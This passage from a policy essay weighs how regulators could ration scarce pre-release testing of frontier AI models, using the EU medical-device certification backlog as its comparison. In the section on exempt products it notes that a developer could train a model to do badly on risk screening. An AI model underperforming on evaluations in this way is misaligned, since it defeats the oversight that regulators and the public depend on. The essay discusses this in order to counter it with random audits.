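Making the other 23 wait would work badly. After one year, a newly finished model would join a line of 23 and wait about seven and a half months for its test to begin. By then its developer would probably have a better model and want that one tested instead. A maker of hip implants can tolerate such a delay much more easily, because its product will still be worth selling.

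Now suppose that 15 of the 60 releases are high-risk. Large developers make 40 of the releases, including 12 of the high-risk ones. The outcome depends on the order of service:

| Who goes first | High-risk models tested, out of 15 | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| First to apply | About 9 | Late applicants |
| Highest risk | About 13 | Models that seem harmless |
| Largest developers | About 11 | All small developers |
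| Smallest developers | About 8 | Most releases by large developers |
| Highest bidder | Depends on the bids | Developers with little money |

Assessing the riskiest models first requires an estimate of their risk beforehand. The table assumes a half-week screening of every model, which takes 30 team-weeks, enough for five full assessments. It also assumes that the screening raises no false alarms and misses three of the 15 high-risk models, which then compete with the ordinary models for the remaining places. Even so, this order does better than the others. With a much less accurate screening, it could do worse than assessing models in the order they arrive.

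Developers would soon learn to book places in a first-come, first-served queue for models they hadn't finished training, so the queue would be less fair than it seems. A developer's size is a reasonable stand-in for risk as long as only large companies can afford to build the most capable models. But if testing is a condition of release, serving large developers first would shut small ones out entirely.

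Allocating assessments by payment would favour whoever loses most from a delay, which has little to do with how dangerous their system is. But the money could pay for more testers. Each extra team could do about seven assessments a year, so a little over three more teams would close the gap. To protect the testers' independence, the money should go into a common fund that pays whichever team does the work.

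Regulators could also vary the depth of testing. If the 15 high-risk models get the full six weeks, the other 45 can get almost three weeks each. This seems better than leaving 23 releases untested. However, somebody has to pick the 15, and a team that finds something worrying in its third week would need more time.

Six team-weeks don't fit into the American 30-day window unless at least two teams work on the same model at once. If three companies want to launch in the same month, they need six teams, even if all five are idle for the rest of the quarter.

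### Lessons from the device backlog

The EU made certificates mandatory when few bodies could issue them, so the lesson is to build capacity first. This should be easier for frontier models, because there are few of them. The example needs eight or nine teams, whereas Europe's notified bodies have almost 4,900 assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts, and take no money from AI developers. Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that the government should commission tests before a crisis. Scale would benefit because it sells such tests, but waiting until a dangerous model exists would leave little time to write them.

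AI tests become outdated quickly. A notified body's knowledge of hip implants is useful for decades, but a hacking test may be too easy for new models within a year. Governments therefore need people who can keep writing new tests more than they need a large collection of finished ones.

Staggered dates matter less for AI than for devices, at least if the rule covers only new releases. The EU had to replace more than 25,000 old device certificates, and there is no comparable stock of old frontier models. Phasing in the duty by type of risk would still help. The June order does something like this by covering only hacking ability. A government could add tests for biological risks once it had enough biologists.

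Newcomers had the most trouble finding a notified body in 2022. Reserving four of the 37 AI assessments for them would take only 24 team-weeks, and other developers could use any place still unclaimed a month beforehand. But many newcomers' models are well behind the frontier, and an early exemption would help these developers more than a guaranteed place for an assessment they don't need. The reserved places should go to newcomers whose models do well enough in a short screening to be worth a full assessment.

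Nobody funded notified bodies through quiet periods in 2025. Such funding is even more useful for AI assessors than for device assessors, because a team with no model to test can write harder tests. In the example, the unassigned 15% comes to 39 team-weeks a year. A fee per test wouldn't reliably pay for those weeks, but a yearly levy on developers would. Brundage and colleagues also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

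The last lesson is to check products that skip assessment. In Europe, a company can avoid a notified body by making modest claims about its software. An AI developer could call a new model a minor update, or train it to do badly on the screening. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Fully assessing a few exempt models, chosen at random, would help. Two a year would take 12 team-weeks and give developers some reason to be honest.

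Open-weight models from abroad are a harder case, because a foreign developer may never ask for permission. Scale suggests the government should be able to evaluate such a model within days of its release. Although the government couldn't recall the model, it could warn the organisations most at risk.

### Standards and timing

Even with plenty of testers, there would still be no agreement on what a model must do to pass. The government treated the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards as grounds for withdrawal, while Anthropic considered it minor. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. Developers have an interest in a lenient scale, so somebody else should decide which score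 justifies blocking a release.

A pass also wouldn't stay valid for long. A device certificate can last five years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the system. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This is sensible, but every lapse may create more work for the same teams. If half of the 37 assessed models needed a two-week recheck during the year, the rechecks would take another 37 team-weeks, as much time as six full assessments.

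The other problem is that harm can come before release, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. The June order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but its 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release. If a company keeps a model internal, that period may never begin.

Regulators could require a test before a company starts using a powerful model internally. In the example, a two-week test for all 60 models would take 120 team-weeks, more than half of the total capacity. Testing only the 15 high-risk models would take 30 team-weeks, leaving time for five fewer full assessments before release. That seems worthwhile if the worst accidents will happen during internal use, but the requirement depends on the company telling someone that the model exists.
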